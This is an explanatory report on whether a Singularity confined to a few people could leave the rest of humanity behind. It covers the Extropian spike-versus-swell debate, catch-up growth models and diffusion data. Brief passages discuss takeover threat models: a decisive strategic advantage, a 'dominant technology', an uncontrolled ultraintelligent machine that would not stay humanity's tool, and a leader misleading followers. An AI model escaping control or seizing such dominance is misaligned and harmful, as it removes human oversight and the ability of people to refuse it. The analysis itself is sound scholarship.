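# Could a Singularity confined to a few people leave the rest of humanity permanently behind?

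## What a narrow Singularity is and what an unbridgeable gap would mean

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes progress so fast that earlier expectations of the future fail. A single laboratory, a government or a group of enhanced people could gain the new capability first, although people usually imagine the Singularity happening to humanity as a whole. Everyone else would carry on with the old means and might never catch up. Whether that could happen depends on how a Singularity would work and on what "catching up" means, because a group can be behind in more than one way.

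### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Suppose somebody builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

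In Good's argument, the gap is between the machine and all of humanity. If nobody controls the machine, everyone is behind, including the people who built it. A gap between one group of humans and the rest can arise only if some people control the machine or become the superior intelligence themselves.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made "the Singularity" the usual name for all this. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's argument but rejected its condition, because he thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He defined the Singularity as the point at which old models of the world stop working and a new reality takes over, and he thought superhuman intelligence would cause it. Without such intelligence, he expected only a "glut of technical riches". He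 said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" with it, or large networks might do so together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, or biology might raise people to that level by improving the brain. Vinge thought "intelligence amplification", his name for work on interfaces and networks, was very likely an easier route than AI alone.

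Vernor Vinge listed two symptoms of an approaching Singularity with opposing effects. Truly productive work was becoming the business of a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity, but ideas were also spreading faster. When he began writing in the 1960s, a radical idea took decades to sink in, and by 1993 it took about eighteen months, though he allowed that his own imagination might be failing with age. He also expected a race in which a country that banned the next advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

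### Spike and swell

A spike is a Singularity in which only a small group gains the new capability, while a swell is one in which most of humanity gains it together. Both terms come from the Extropians mailing list, where people who hoped to outgrow human limits through technology debated such ideas in the 1990s.

People worried about a narrow Singularity before anyone had clearly defined one. In 1997 Anders Sandberg, then a researcher in Stockholm, asked the list whether it wanted a singularity in which a "small nano-elite", the few who control nanotechnology, transcends and leaves everyone else behind. One member replied that he did, as long as he was part of the elite. In *Re: Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Sandberg (1997) admitted that most of the list's members probably secretly thought the same.

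It isn't clear who first contrasted "spike" with "swell". A full definition of both comes from an exchange on 9 May 1998 between Sandberg and Dan Clemmensen, whose *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) had sketched possible routes. In the summary that Sandberg (1998) accepted as a good one in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, a spike starts with one person or at most a few, takes days or weeks, and ends with a single superintelligence. A swell starts with much of the research community or the whole of society, takes perhaps a decade, and ends with many superintelligences. The words must be older than this exchange, because Clemmensen wrote that he was giving "the 1998 version" of the spike and that Sandberg had "restated" the swell. Later that day, Clemmensen (1998) recalled in *Re: Spike or Swell* that the list had once used the words as alternatives, so the list should be credited with the contrast,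 and Sandberg and Clemmensen with the definitions.

Clemmensen and Sandberg's dispute rested on a disagreement about intelligence amplification. Clemmensen supposed that one person working with computers could find a technique that raises intelligence enough to find the next technique quickly, and so on. Sandberg supposed that each technique mostly improves particular skills, while the next obstacle lies in another field. Someone who has invented a better interface still has to learn nanotechnology to get round a hardware problem, and it may be quicker to give the interface to people who already know nanotechnology. Sharing tools in this way would spread the advance across many people. The day before, Sandberg had said he was very sceptical that any one breakthrough could leave everyone but its initiator behind, because nothing like that had ever happened.

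Clemmensen granted that movable type, the computer and the graphical interface all amplified intelligence without leading to a spike. Believers in the spike reply that it can happen only once, so past cases are no guide. This reply dismisses the evidence against a spike but gives no reason to expect one. Sandberg offered a reason in a later survey of the field, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concluding that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if mental capital can be copied, as it could be with AI or emulated brains. Someone who could run thousands of copies of an AI that knows both interfaces and nanotechnology would have much less need for outside specialists, but would still have to wait for experiments and factories.

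The word "spike" has another meaning, which causes confusion. The Australian writer Damien Broderick published *The Spike* in 1997, using the term only as a catchy synonym for Vinge's Singularity, and in *Spike or Swell* (1998) he objected to how the list had used it. (Sandberg wondered in *Re: Spike or Swell* (1998) whether the list's original thread was older than the book.) Broderick explained in *That swell spike* (2001) that technological curves stay fairly flat for thousands of years and then rise sharply within a few centuries or decades, so what feels like a powerful swell to the people living through it looks like a spike on a long enough chart. His spike describes how steeply technology advances over time, and all of humanity could advance together.

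Speed and participation are separate, though the 1998 definitions tied them together. In Sandberg's survey, a singularity may be local (one entity or a small group takes off) or global (the whole economy does), and either kind may be fast or slow. A company that pulled ahead of the rest of the world over fifteen years would be a slow spike, while a cheap treatment that raised the intelligence of billions of people within a year would be a fast swell. In *Re: ists and isms*, Sandberg (2001) gives a one-line definition that mentions only participation: a swell involves a large part of society, and a spike involves "just a few or one agent".

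Not everyone on the list thought the distinction mattered. Atkins (2001), in *Re: Repent, for the End of the World is near*, argued that the outcome would be substantially the same whether a few people advanced far beyond everyone else or the masses advanced just as fast, because the cost of the technology would drop so sharply that it would spread extremely quickly. If she was right about the cost, a Singularity that began with a few people would become widespread before it did much harm. But a low cost helps outsiders only if the owners are willing to sell the technology or outsiders can copy it without them.

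Several kinds of group could keep a Singularity to themselves. A company might build an AI that is very good at AI research and keep it to itself. A state might take control of the laboratories on its territory and back them with its army and legal system. A coalition of states or firms might pool its chips and results, which would make the group bigger but still leave out most of humanity. Enhanced people might carry the advantage in their own brains or genes, where outsiders could not simply download it.

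### Gaps in ability, understanding and power

In this report, the leader is the group at the frontier, and a follower is any group behind it. A gap in ability is a difference in what the two can do. A gap in understanding exists when the follower cannot grasp what the leader is doing, and a gap in power exists when the follower cannot refuse the leader. Any of these gaps is unbridgeable if followers cannot close it by their own efforts, which include research, copying and theft. Gifts don't count, nor do sales that the leader can stop at will, because the leader can reopen a gap that narrows only with its permission.

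A gap in ability is most clearly unbridgeable when the follower's lag keeps growing whatever the follower does. A follower that stays exactly a year behind never catches up, but it gets everything the leader has a year later. How bad that is depends on what the leader can do with the year. Ability may also have a ceiling. One model in Sandberg's survey assumes a finite stock of useful knowledge, so growth looks exponential at first and then flattens out. Under such a ceiling, a follower that keeps advancing eventually reaches it too, and even an enormous gap is temporary unless the leader uses the interval to stop the follower from advancing.

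A gap in understanding is unbridgeable if no amount of time or teaching could close it, which is roughly what Vinge expected between humans and their successors. A follower who takes ten years to understand a proof that took the leader an afternoon has still bridged a wide gap. A gap in power is unbridgeable if the follower cannot refuse the leader now and cannot gain the ability to do so later. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

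One of these gaps can easily be large while another is small. Engineers in a poor country may understand how an advanced chip factory works but have no prospect of building one. A firm that runs an open-weight model, an AI model whose maker has published its trained parameters, can do much of what the maker does with it while understanding far less about why it works. Two rivals may be nearly equal in scientific ability, but one may have far more power because it controls the only supply of something the other needs.

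Sandberg (1998), in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, worried about the case where a group is far behind in ability but can still refuse. He thought much would depend on whether the "have-nots" could seriously hurt the "haves". If they could not, he expected the haves to keep growing stronger amid mutual ill feeling, since breaking off contact would be easier than getting rid of anyone. If they could, say through terrorism, the haves would have a motive to outrun the threat, control it or neutralise the people behind it. He suspected that weapons were improving faster than defences, which would let even a backward group keep a veto. But that veto would give the group no share in what the haves possess, and it would give the haves a reason to strike first.

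A follower without any veto may still live well, but only through the leader's goodwill. In Vinge's paraphrase, Good's proposed rule for this situation is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge called the idea wonderful, but said that most of his friends didn't believe it and that the benefit of following it is hard to explain.

### From a lag in months to a ratio

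To tell whether a gap in ability is growing, we have to measure it. One way is the time lag, L, which is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level. Another is the capability ratio, which is the leader's capability divided by the follower's, on some stated measure. If capability doubles every D months, we can calculate either the lag or the ratio from the other.

Let the leader's capability after t months be C × 2^(t/D), where C is the starting level. The follower has now what the leader had L months ago, which is C × 2^((t−L)/D). Divide the leader's figure by the follower's, and both C and t drop out:

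capability ratio = 2^(L/D)

L/D is the number of times capability doubles during the lag. If the lag and the doubling time are both 12 months, the leader is one doubling ahead and twice as capable. If the doubling time is one month instead, the leader is twelve doublings ahead and 4,096 times as capable.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a 12-month lag | Capability ratio | Lag that would keep the ratio at 2 |
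|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 3 months |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 | 1 month |

So a one-year lag may be a small gap or a vast one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of development into years or months. If thirty years of progress took three, a follower one year behind would lack what used to be ten years of progress.

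While D stays fixed, a constant lag means a constant ratio. Under superexponential growth, where the percentage growth rate itself rises, D shrinks and the ratio widens even if the lag stays the same. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, and so on, with the follower always 12 months behind on the same path. The ratio is 2 at month 12, nearly 5 at month 21, and about 17 a little after month 23. Taken literally, the leader's curve reaches infinity at month 24, which hardly anybody believes would happen. But long before then, the follower would have to keep shortening its lag just to stop the ratio from growing.

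The absolute difference between two levels is a worse guide than the lag or the ratio. Singularity Weblog's *Is the Singularity Steering us Toward the Greatest Inequality in History?* starts one curve at 1 and another at 2, doubles both 100 times, and treats the resulting difference of about 1.27 × 10^30 as a sign of gargantuan inequality. But the higher curve is still twice the lower one and one doubling ahead, as it was at the start.

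The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on what one counts. Vinge pointed out that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight. Being 4,096 times faster may therefore matter little for a task that speed can't solve. But in an auction where the higher bidder takes everything, having 1.01 times as much money is enough to win.

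## The 1998 debate on whether growth outruns the spread of knowledge

Whether a gap in ability closes depends on how fast the leader advances and on how fast its knowledge reaches everyone else. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a Singularity for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because conversations about the idea tended to wander before anyone had examined a single claim properly. Thirteen wrote comments, and Vinge replied. An open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson hadn't asked who would take part in a Singularity, but several commentators had views on that.

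### Who would take part

The physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford thought most of humanity would not be left permanently behind. He expected glitches and power failures to interrupt any small group trying to separate itself from the rest. He called these a "resistive term", the phrase physicists use for the part of an equation that represents friction or drag. Those who did get out of view would still depend on the necessities of life, and would have to protect these from people who envied them. So he thought they could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else.

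Outrage is hard to reconcile with Benford's expectation that most of humanity would be barely aware that anyone had left. Friction also doesn't close a gap by itself, because it can slow the leader while the followers stand still. Michael Nielsen, another physicist among the commentators, raised further objections in *Singularity* (Nielsen, 1998). He suggested that a superintelligence might find its way around the resistive terms, and he asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once an interruption was over. He did accept Benford's useful point that an individual may pass through a Singularity quickly while a large group takes much longer, so each timescale needs its own argument.

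Vinge disagreed with Benford only about how much the leader would depend on the followers. He found it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't much need the people who stayed behind. If Vinge is right, the followers have leverage over the leader only until it can supply its own energy, materials and machines. Neither estimated how long that would take.

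Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity. He doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and doubted even more that it would transform the world within weeks. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything, it would need money and the cooperation of people, firms and other machines, most of which would keep to their own pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had visibly improved only recently, once firms had reorganised their work around them. He therefore expected a lone superintelligence to speed up the whole economy a little.

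This is a good argument against a spike, since a leader that has to hire, buy and sell to use its advantage gives some of it away. But More made a large exception for the case where full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrive before superintelligence. A leader with enough robots of its own wouldn't have to wait for other people's firms. He also accepted that millions of superfast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, though he still expected no radical break. He seems to have imagined those minds spread through society, but one company could own all of them.

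The argument about slow institutions continued in the open discussion, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) disagreed about whether a faster supply of ideas would change anything. Hal Finney, a programmer, imagined laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and foresaw a "social shear" in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people can absorb change has long limited economic growth. His reply is a reason to doubt a sudden break in the growth of the whole economy, but it is less reassuring about the gap between groups. If absorption is the bottleneck, a group that absorbs ideas faster than the others will pull away from them even when everyone can read the same ideas.

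Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of building superintelligence as soon as possible, wrote that the Singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us". He described two stages. In the first, which might last a generation, the first transhumans speed up progress and "social fabrics rupture". In the second, an AI that can improve itself takes off, possibly in a fraction of a second. By "everyone" he meant every intelligent species, and he didn't mean that they would all benefit. He admitted he didn't know whether a Singularity would upgrade humans or take them apart for their atoms. His claim therefore doesn't imply that the gains would be widely shared, since everyone would be affected even if a single machine gained all of it.

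### Sandberg's question about diffusion

Anders Sandberg's comment came closest to treating the gap as a problem of rates. He argued that differences between groups and individuals will grow if technological change is cumulative and outpaces the spread of knowledge. He asked whether the equalising forces are strong enough to keep those differences finite, or whether one small group could come to dominate technology totally.

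He thought change was, on the whole, cumulative. Few technologies have been lost, though people did forget how to make Roman concrete. A Greek engineer could do what the Egyptians had done centuries before and more, and a modern engineer can do what the Greek could. Advantages also build on each other, since people who profit from one new technology are more likely to get the next one early. Many poor countries were doing reasonably well in 1998 but looked almost static beside the West, and richer countries could better afford the scientists and engineers who would speed up growth further. Researchers in poor countries often couldn't pay for the important journals. They also had trouble publishing in them, partly because they had few cited publications.

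Sandberg weighed this against several ways in which knowledge spreads. Scientists publish expensive results, which others can use to move ahead of the original work (the makers of open-weight models now do something similar). Rich groups give away some of their surplus. Trade in information is especially promising because the seller keeps what it sold, and comparative advantage means that even a very advanced group can gain from trading with a much less advanced one. But he conceded that people with advanced information may trade it mostly with each other, since those without it have little to offer in return. Trade would then reduce differences among the advanced groups without helping everyone else catch up.

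Sandberg put more weight on the speed of adoption. The number of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly among enthusiasts and the rich, then rising steeply and levelling off. These curves seemed to be getting steeper. Swedes had nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone else had one, but by 1998 owning one was no longer a sign of status. He applied the same reasoning to fears that the rich would use gene therapy to become a genetic upper class. Such differences would become noticeable only if the therapy took much longer than a human generation to spread, which he thought highly unlikely. He rightly cautioned that we have to compare the speed of adoption with the speed at which new technologies appear.

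Vinge replied that geography would matter much less in future. He suggested that something like a third world might persist but be scattered around the world, perhaps "city block by city block". He also thought latecomers would lose an old advantage. In the past, a country without telephones could install the newest system while richer countries were reluctant to scrap the one they had paid for. Vinge expected new infrastructure to be so much better and so easy to install that even owners of the old kind would have to switch.

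Sandberg's most original argument concerns the size of the leading group. As knowledge grows, a development project needs specialists from more and more fields, so a small group has to grow as it hires the ones it lacks. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group that could go on developing indefinitely is somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. A spike is impossible if the minimum is close to the whole world economy, but if it's the population of a small nation, most states could achieve one, though a laboratory could not. Copies of an AI could lower the minimum, however, by doing the work of human specialists.

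Sandberg also considered what he called a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. To qualify, it must be impossible to stop with any other technology, including simple countermeasures such as hiding and infiltration. Its owner must be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology, and must be able to detect attempts to do so. The owner must also be clearly willing to use it for domination, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons did not qualify, because the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably not qualify either, since plenty of earlier research, prototypes and competing groups would surround the first success. This reasoning depends on the first success being a small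 step beyond what others have. He had been less sure of that in February, when he warned that secretly planned jumps ahead could let one player become dominant before anybody reacted, and recommended that the leading players demand openness from each other.

That February post is gloomier in general, and it contains a small mathematical model. Sandberg gave each of N groups a capability Y that changes at the rate

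kY + l(S − NmY)

Here k is the growth rate a group has by itself, S is the groups' total capability, l is the strength of diffusion, and m is how much a group loses by sharing. Subtracting one group's equation from another's shows that the difference between the two groups grows at the rate k − lmN. If groups lose nothing by sharing, m is zero and the difference grows at the rate k, however much they help each other. Sandberg concluded that helping others won't bridge the gap and that the leader would have to slow down.

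But this result is about absolute differences, and in the same equations the capability ratio shrinks. Two groups that start at 2 and 1, with k = 0.07, l = 0.05 and free sharing, reach about 9.2 and 7.2 after ten years. The difference between them has doubled, but the leader is only 1.28 times as capable as the follower, and the ratio keeps moving towards 1. Diffusion always has this effect eventually in Sandberg's equations, because they assume that every group absorbs the same share of the world's total capability, however little it already knows. Under that assumption, a village without electricity would learn as much from a new chip design as a rival chip maker would.

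### Two models of catching up

Economists had been working on a version of this problem since the 1960s. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier than their neighbours, and proposed that education speeds the spread of technology. Their paper *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966) presents two models of how practice lags behind the best available knowledge.

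In their first model, the time lag is fixed for a given level of education and shorter for people with more education, so the capability ratio again depends on how far the frontier moves during the lag. With a lag of ten years and a frontier that grows at 2 percent a year, the ratio is 1.2. If the frontier grew at 100 percent a year (compounded continuously, so it multiplies by about 2.7 each year), the same lag would give a ratio of about 22,000. Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable to assume that people would take just as long to adopt new techniques when those techniques had become much more profitable.

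In the second model, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each year:

follower's yearly gain = f × (leader's level − follower's level)

The ratio r is the follower's level divided by the leader's. Catching up raises r by f(1 − r) a year, while the leader's growth at rate g lowers it by gr. The two effects cancel when f(1 − r) = gr, so r settles at f/(f + g). With f = 0.1 and g = 0.02, the follower settles at 0.83 of the leader's level. With g = 1, it settles at 0.09, which makes the leader eleven times as capable. Once r settles, the follower grows as fast as the leader, so the relative gap stops widening.

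Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel compared this with another form of diffusion, known as logistic. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of the handbook chapter they published in 2005, treated the most productive country as the frontier and other countries as followers. For a follower with no growth of its own, the logistic form is

follower's yearly gain = f × follower's level × (1 − r)

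The follower's percentage growth rate is now f(1 − r). It keeps pace with the leader when this equals g, so r settles at 1 − g/f. But that works only if g is smaller than f. If g is larger, the follower can't grow as fast as the leader at any distance, and the capability ratio rises without limit. (When the two are exactly equal, the draft gives a constant ratio, but its own equation makes the ratio creep upwards for ever.)

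The table shows where both models settle when f is 0.1. The lags follow from the ratios and the leader's growth rate.

| Leader's growth rate, g | Capability ratio, Nelson and Phelps | Time lag | Capability ratio, logistic | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 9.1 years | 1.25 | 11 years |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 8.1 years | 2 | 14 years |
| 0.09 | 1.9 | 7.1 years | 10 | 26 years |
| 0.20 | 3 | 5.5 years | no limit | no limit |
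| 1 | 11 | 2.4 years | no limit | no limit |

At 2 percent growth it hardly matters which model is right, and data on a follower that was doing well wouldn't easily distinguish them. Their predictions diverge when growth is fast. Suppose a leader is a thousand times as capable as a follower. In the Nelson and Phelps model, the follower gains a tenth of the difference in a year, which is about a hundred times its existing capability. Its growth rate rises without limit as it falls further behind. In the logistic model, the same follower gains just under 10 percent, because what it can absorb depends on what it already has, and having a thousand times more to copy doesn't help. If the two had started equal and the leader had grown at g = 1, after ten years the leader would be about 11 times as capable as the follower in the Nelson and Phelps model and about 9,000 times as capable in the logistic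 model.

Benhabib and Spiegel justified the logistic form by the difficulty of adopting distant technologies, since a machine that suits a country with plenty of capital and engineers may be useless in a country with neither. In the Nelson and Phelps model, catch-up speeds up without limit as the gap widens, which is more plausible when the follower can copy a finished product without mastering the earlier stages. Somebody who obtains a trained AI model doesn't have to repeat the research behind it, though they still need the chips to run it. I suspect most real cases fall in between, because the design is easy to copy but the factory is not.

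Both models also change if the follower does its own research. The outcome then depends on the leader's own growth rate minus the follower's. If the leader grows at 1 and the follower's own research gives it 0.95, with f still at 0.1, even the logistic follower settles at half the leader's level. So a follower that can grow at a similar rate by itself doesn't fall ever further behind just because growth is very fast. The danger is greatest for followers that rely entirely on copying.

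Two features of a Singularity make the outlook worse than the table shows. First, under superexponential growth g keeps rising, so the capability ratio has no ceiling even in the Nelson and Phelps model. Second, f can fall. Benhabib and Spiegel pointed out that know-how in this framework flows to followers without patents or owners, but a leader that keeps its methods secret can push f towards zero. A follower without research of its own then stays where it is in both models.

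### What happened between countries

Sandberg had expected faster adoption to make differences in access less pronounced. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri later measured two things that his argument doesn't separate, when a technology arrives and how much people use it. Their paper *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) covers 139 countries and 25 major technologies invented over the last two centuries. It builds on a method that Comin and Bart Hobijn published in 2010. For example, graphs of the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy over time have much the same shape in different countries. A curve further to the right means that telephones arrived later, by a period called the adoption lag, and a lower curve means that the country uses them less intensively. Comin and Mestieri accounted for richer people buying more technology, so the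 second measure doesn't just reflect income.

The average adoption lag was 42 years, longer than a human generation. Sandberg had thought a technology was highly unlikely to take more than a generation to spread, although he was thinking of people within a society and of future technologies. He was right about the direction. Over two hundred years, adoption lags fell more in the slow countries than in the fast ones, so the gap between when countries got new technology narrowed.

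But Western and non-Western countries drew apart in how much they used each technology. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and the gap is wider for recent inventions than for those of two centuries ago. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, the differences in diffusion alone widened the income gap by a factor of 2.9, which they put at 75 percent of the actual increase (80 percent in an earlier version of the paper). Slow arrival of technology accounts for a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth.

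So a shrinking time lag is poor evidence that followers are catching up. A country may get its first telephones ten years after the leader instead of fifty and still have too few of them to change how people work. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why use diverged, but they mention possible obstacles such as interest groups that block a technology, a lack of credit, or a lack of roads for trucks. Damien Sullivan had suggested a broader explanation in the 1998 discussion among Finney and colleagues. He argued that the West makes things that people elsewhere understand but cannot produce, because production on that scale needs reliable contracts, mass literacy and trust between strangers. Individuals can move to the West, but the West itself expands slowly. If he was right, people can remain unable to produce a technology for generations even though they understand it.

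The comparison is biased because its "Western" group includes Japan. This counts one of the most successful followers in history as a leader, which makes the rest look worse. Other followers also caught up quickly. In the data Benhabib and Spiegel used, Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong and Thailand were at or near the top for growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) between 1960 and 1995. Some poor countries could therefore catch up with rich ones, even while the average gap widened.

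Benhabib and Spiegel used these data, which cover 84 countries, to test which form of diffusion fits history better. Their equation has a parameter s, and it becomes the Nelson and Phelps model when s is −1 and the logistic model when s is 1. Their main estimates of s were 2.3 and 3.2, which, given the uncertainty, were close enough to 1 to favour the logistic model. They then calculated that a country had needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult over 25 in 1960 to gain on the United States. Twenty-seven countries were below that level, and 22 of them fell further behind over the next 35 years.

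This evidence is only suggestive. Benhabib and Spiegel derived the threshold from the same 35 years of growth data they used to check it, and they said the check was not a formal test. Their estimates of s differ from zero only at the 10 percent significance level. When they used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, their estimate of s was close to 1, but they could no longer distinguish it from zero. One version of their main equation implies that no threshold exists. The evidence leans towards the logistic form for countries growing at a few percent a year, but nobody has data on followers of a leader that doubles its capability every few months.

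By 1995 schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, even though it had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had more schooling too. In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a follower avoids being left behind if its human capital is large enough relative to the leader's, so no fixed amount of education makes a country safe. Schools could keep up with a leader that added a few years of education per person over several decades, but a leader that could multiply its supply of skilled minds by running more copies of an AI would raise the threshold far faster than any school system could follow.

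## Whether those left behind could still understand those ahead

Schooling can help followers catch up only if their minds can take in what the leader knows. People have rarely doubted that humans can learn what other humans know, since a child born in a village without electricity can grow up to design chips. Vernor Vinge thought followers would no longer be able to take in what the leader knew once the leader was more than human.

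### The goldfish analogy

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared the change a Singularity would bring to the difference between humans and "the lower animals". His main reason was speed. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still. Vinge is often credited with the claim that posthumans, the superhuman beings who might come after us, would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Robin Hanson put the claim that way in 1998, but Vinge's essay doesn't mention goldfish.

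Speed alone wouldn't make anyone incomprehensible, but Vinge also thought strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas assume separate, stable minds with slow connections between them. He also described science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" whenever they tried to imagine what came next.

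In his 1998 replies to the commentators, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still leaned towards his earlier, stronger claim, but admitted he had no conclusive argument for it and found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He imagined a creature whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human's, but which coordinated vast amounts of information outside its consciousness. To us it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Those left behind could talk to it, though it might explain its decisions no better than we can explain how we recognise a face.

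Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can hardly imagine, but Vinge expected this to happen within a few years. Later that month, Vinge still wrote that the change would likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee "(or a goldfish :-)" and a human. He repeated the goldfish comparison in a 2008 interview that appears in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*.

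Vinge made the chimpanzee remark in answer to Michael Lorrey, who had argued in the discussion among Finney and colleagues that a Singularity is a horizon. Lorrey's reasoning was that people see further as they become more intelligent, so the part they can't comprehend always stays ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it this way. In a spike, then, the few people enhancing themselves might understand each step while everyone else is baffled by it.

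### Why a human might not be a goldfish

Hanson mainly objected to the idea that every creature is baffled by more advanced minds. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language, which can express an enormous range of claims, and Hanson thought a mind with this ability could understand almost anything if somebody explained it in enough detail. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. A single person can handle only so much complexity, but he saw no such limit for humanity as a whole, because groups already understand things that none of their members do.

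This makes the goldfish a bad comparison, but it doesn't prove that there is nothing above us, because passing one threshold is no evidence against a second. The point about groups also holds better for some tasks than for others. Damien Sullivan had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one because each engineer understands a part and the parts can be tested together. Followers deciding whether to trust a leader's plan need somebody to judge the whole plan, which is harder to divide among people.

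Sullivan argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky's belief that superhuman "Powers" would think on a level we cannot perceive. He pictured all truths as a square and everything humans have learned as a branching tree inside it. A Power might be born with the whole tree built in, as we may be born with a sense of number, and would then explore further branches quickly. But a broad-minded human with enough time and desire to learn could well understand those branches. He compared the difference between a human and a Power to the difference between an old computer and a newer one with more memory and a faster processor.

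Sullivan conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and that beings who think a thousand times faster might "swamp us all" even if we could follow any one of their thoughts. He also admitted that he might never know if he was wrong, since nobody can point to an idea that nobody can grasp. There could still be indirect evidence if a machine kept getting things right in ways that nobody could explain, however hard they tried.

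### Predicting without understanding

Followers might manage without understanding the leader if they could predict it. Hal Finney argued this by analogy with insects. A butterfly doesn't understand humans, but it flies away from large animals, which works fairly well against people with nets. Lice and cockroaches thrive around us. Finney concluded that we might be able to predict the aspects of posthumans that our own picture of the world covers, even if most of their mental life is beyond us.

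Insects' ability to live alongside humans is less reassuring for the people left behind than it sounds. A butterfly's instincts can help it escape a net, but they don't protect it when a farmer ploughs its meadow to grow wheat, because nothing in its experience corresponds to that decision. Cockroaches are also a biased sample, since we don't see the insects that failed to adapt to us.

Nick Bostrom thought humans could predict some things about the world after a Singularity. He complained that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, which created a "mental block". Saying that we can't know anything about that world is much stronger than saying that we know little, and anyone who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to try to steer events. He thought a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and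 that if several were competing, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. Above all, people would create the first superintelligence and so could influence its values. Anyone who knew those values would know roughly what kind of world it would try to make.

Bostrom noted that even if we knew a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, we might be unable to work out how it would arrange matter to do so, or what living in such a world would feel like. A chess beginner can similarly predict that a grandmaster will win, but not how. Bostrom's method also requires that the builders make no serious mistake about the values they give the machine. In a spike, outsiders would also have to know what the leader really wants, and the leader may have reasons to mislead them.

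Michael Nielsen argued that prediction only requires that we not consider every outcome equally likely. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the information available beforehand made it very probable. Nielsen thought we could start predicting what a superintelligence would do by using physics to rule things out. It almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light, for example. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

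Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say as much about social, political and economic institutions. Followers most need predictions about these. For example, they need to know whether the leader will keep a treaty, and they can't infer that from the fact that it can't travel faster than light.

### Cognitive closure and universal explanation

Philosophers have had a dispute like the one between Vinge and his critics, and Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) put Vinge's side in its most exact form. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Rats cannot form some concepts that monkeys can, monkeys cannot form some that humans can, and McGinn saw no reason why the series should end with us. A property that is closed to us may still be real and natural.

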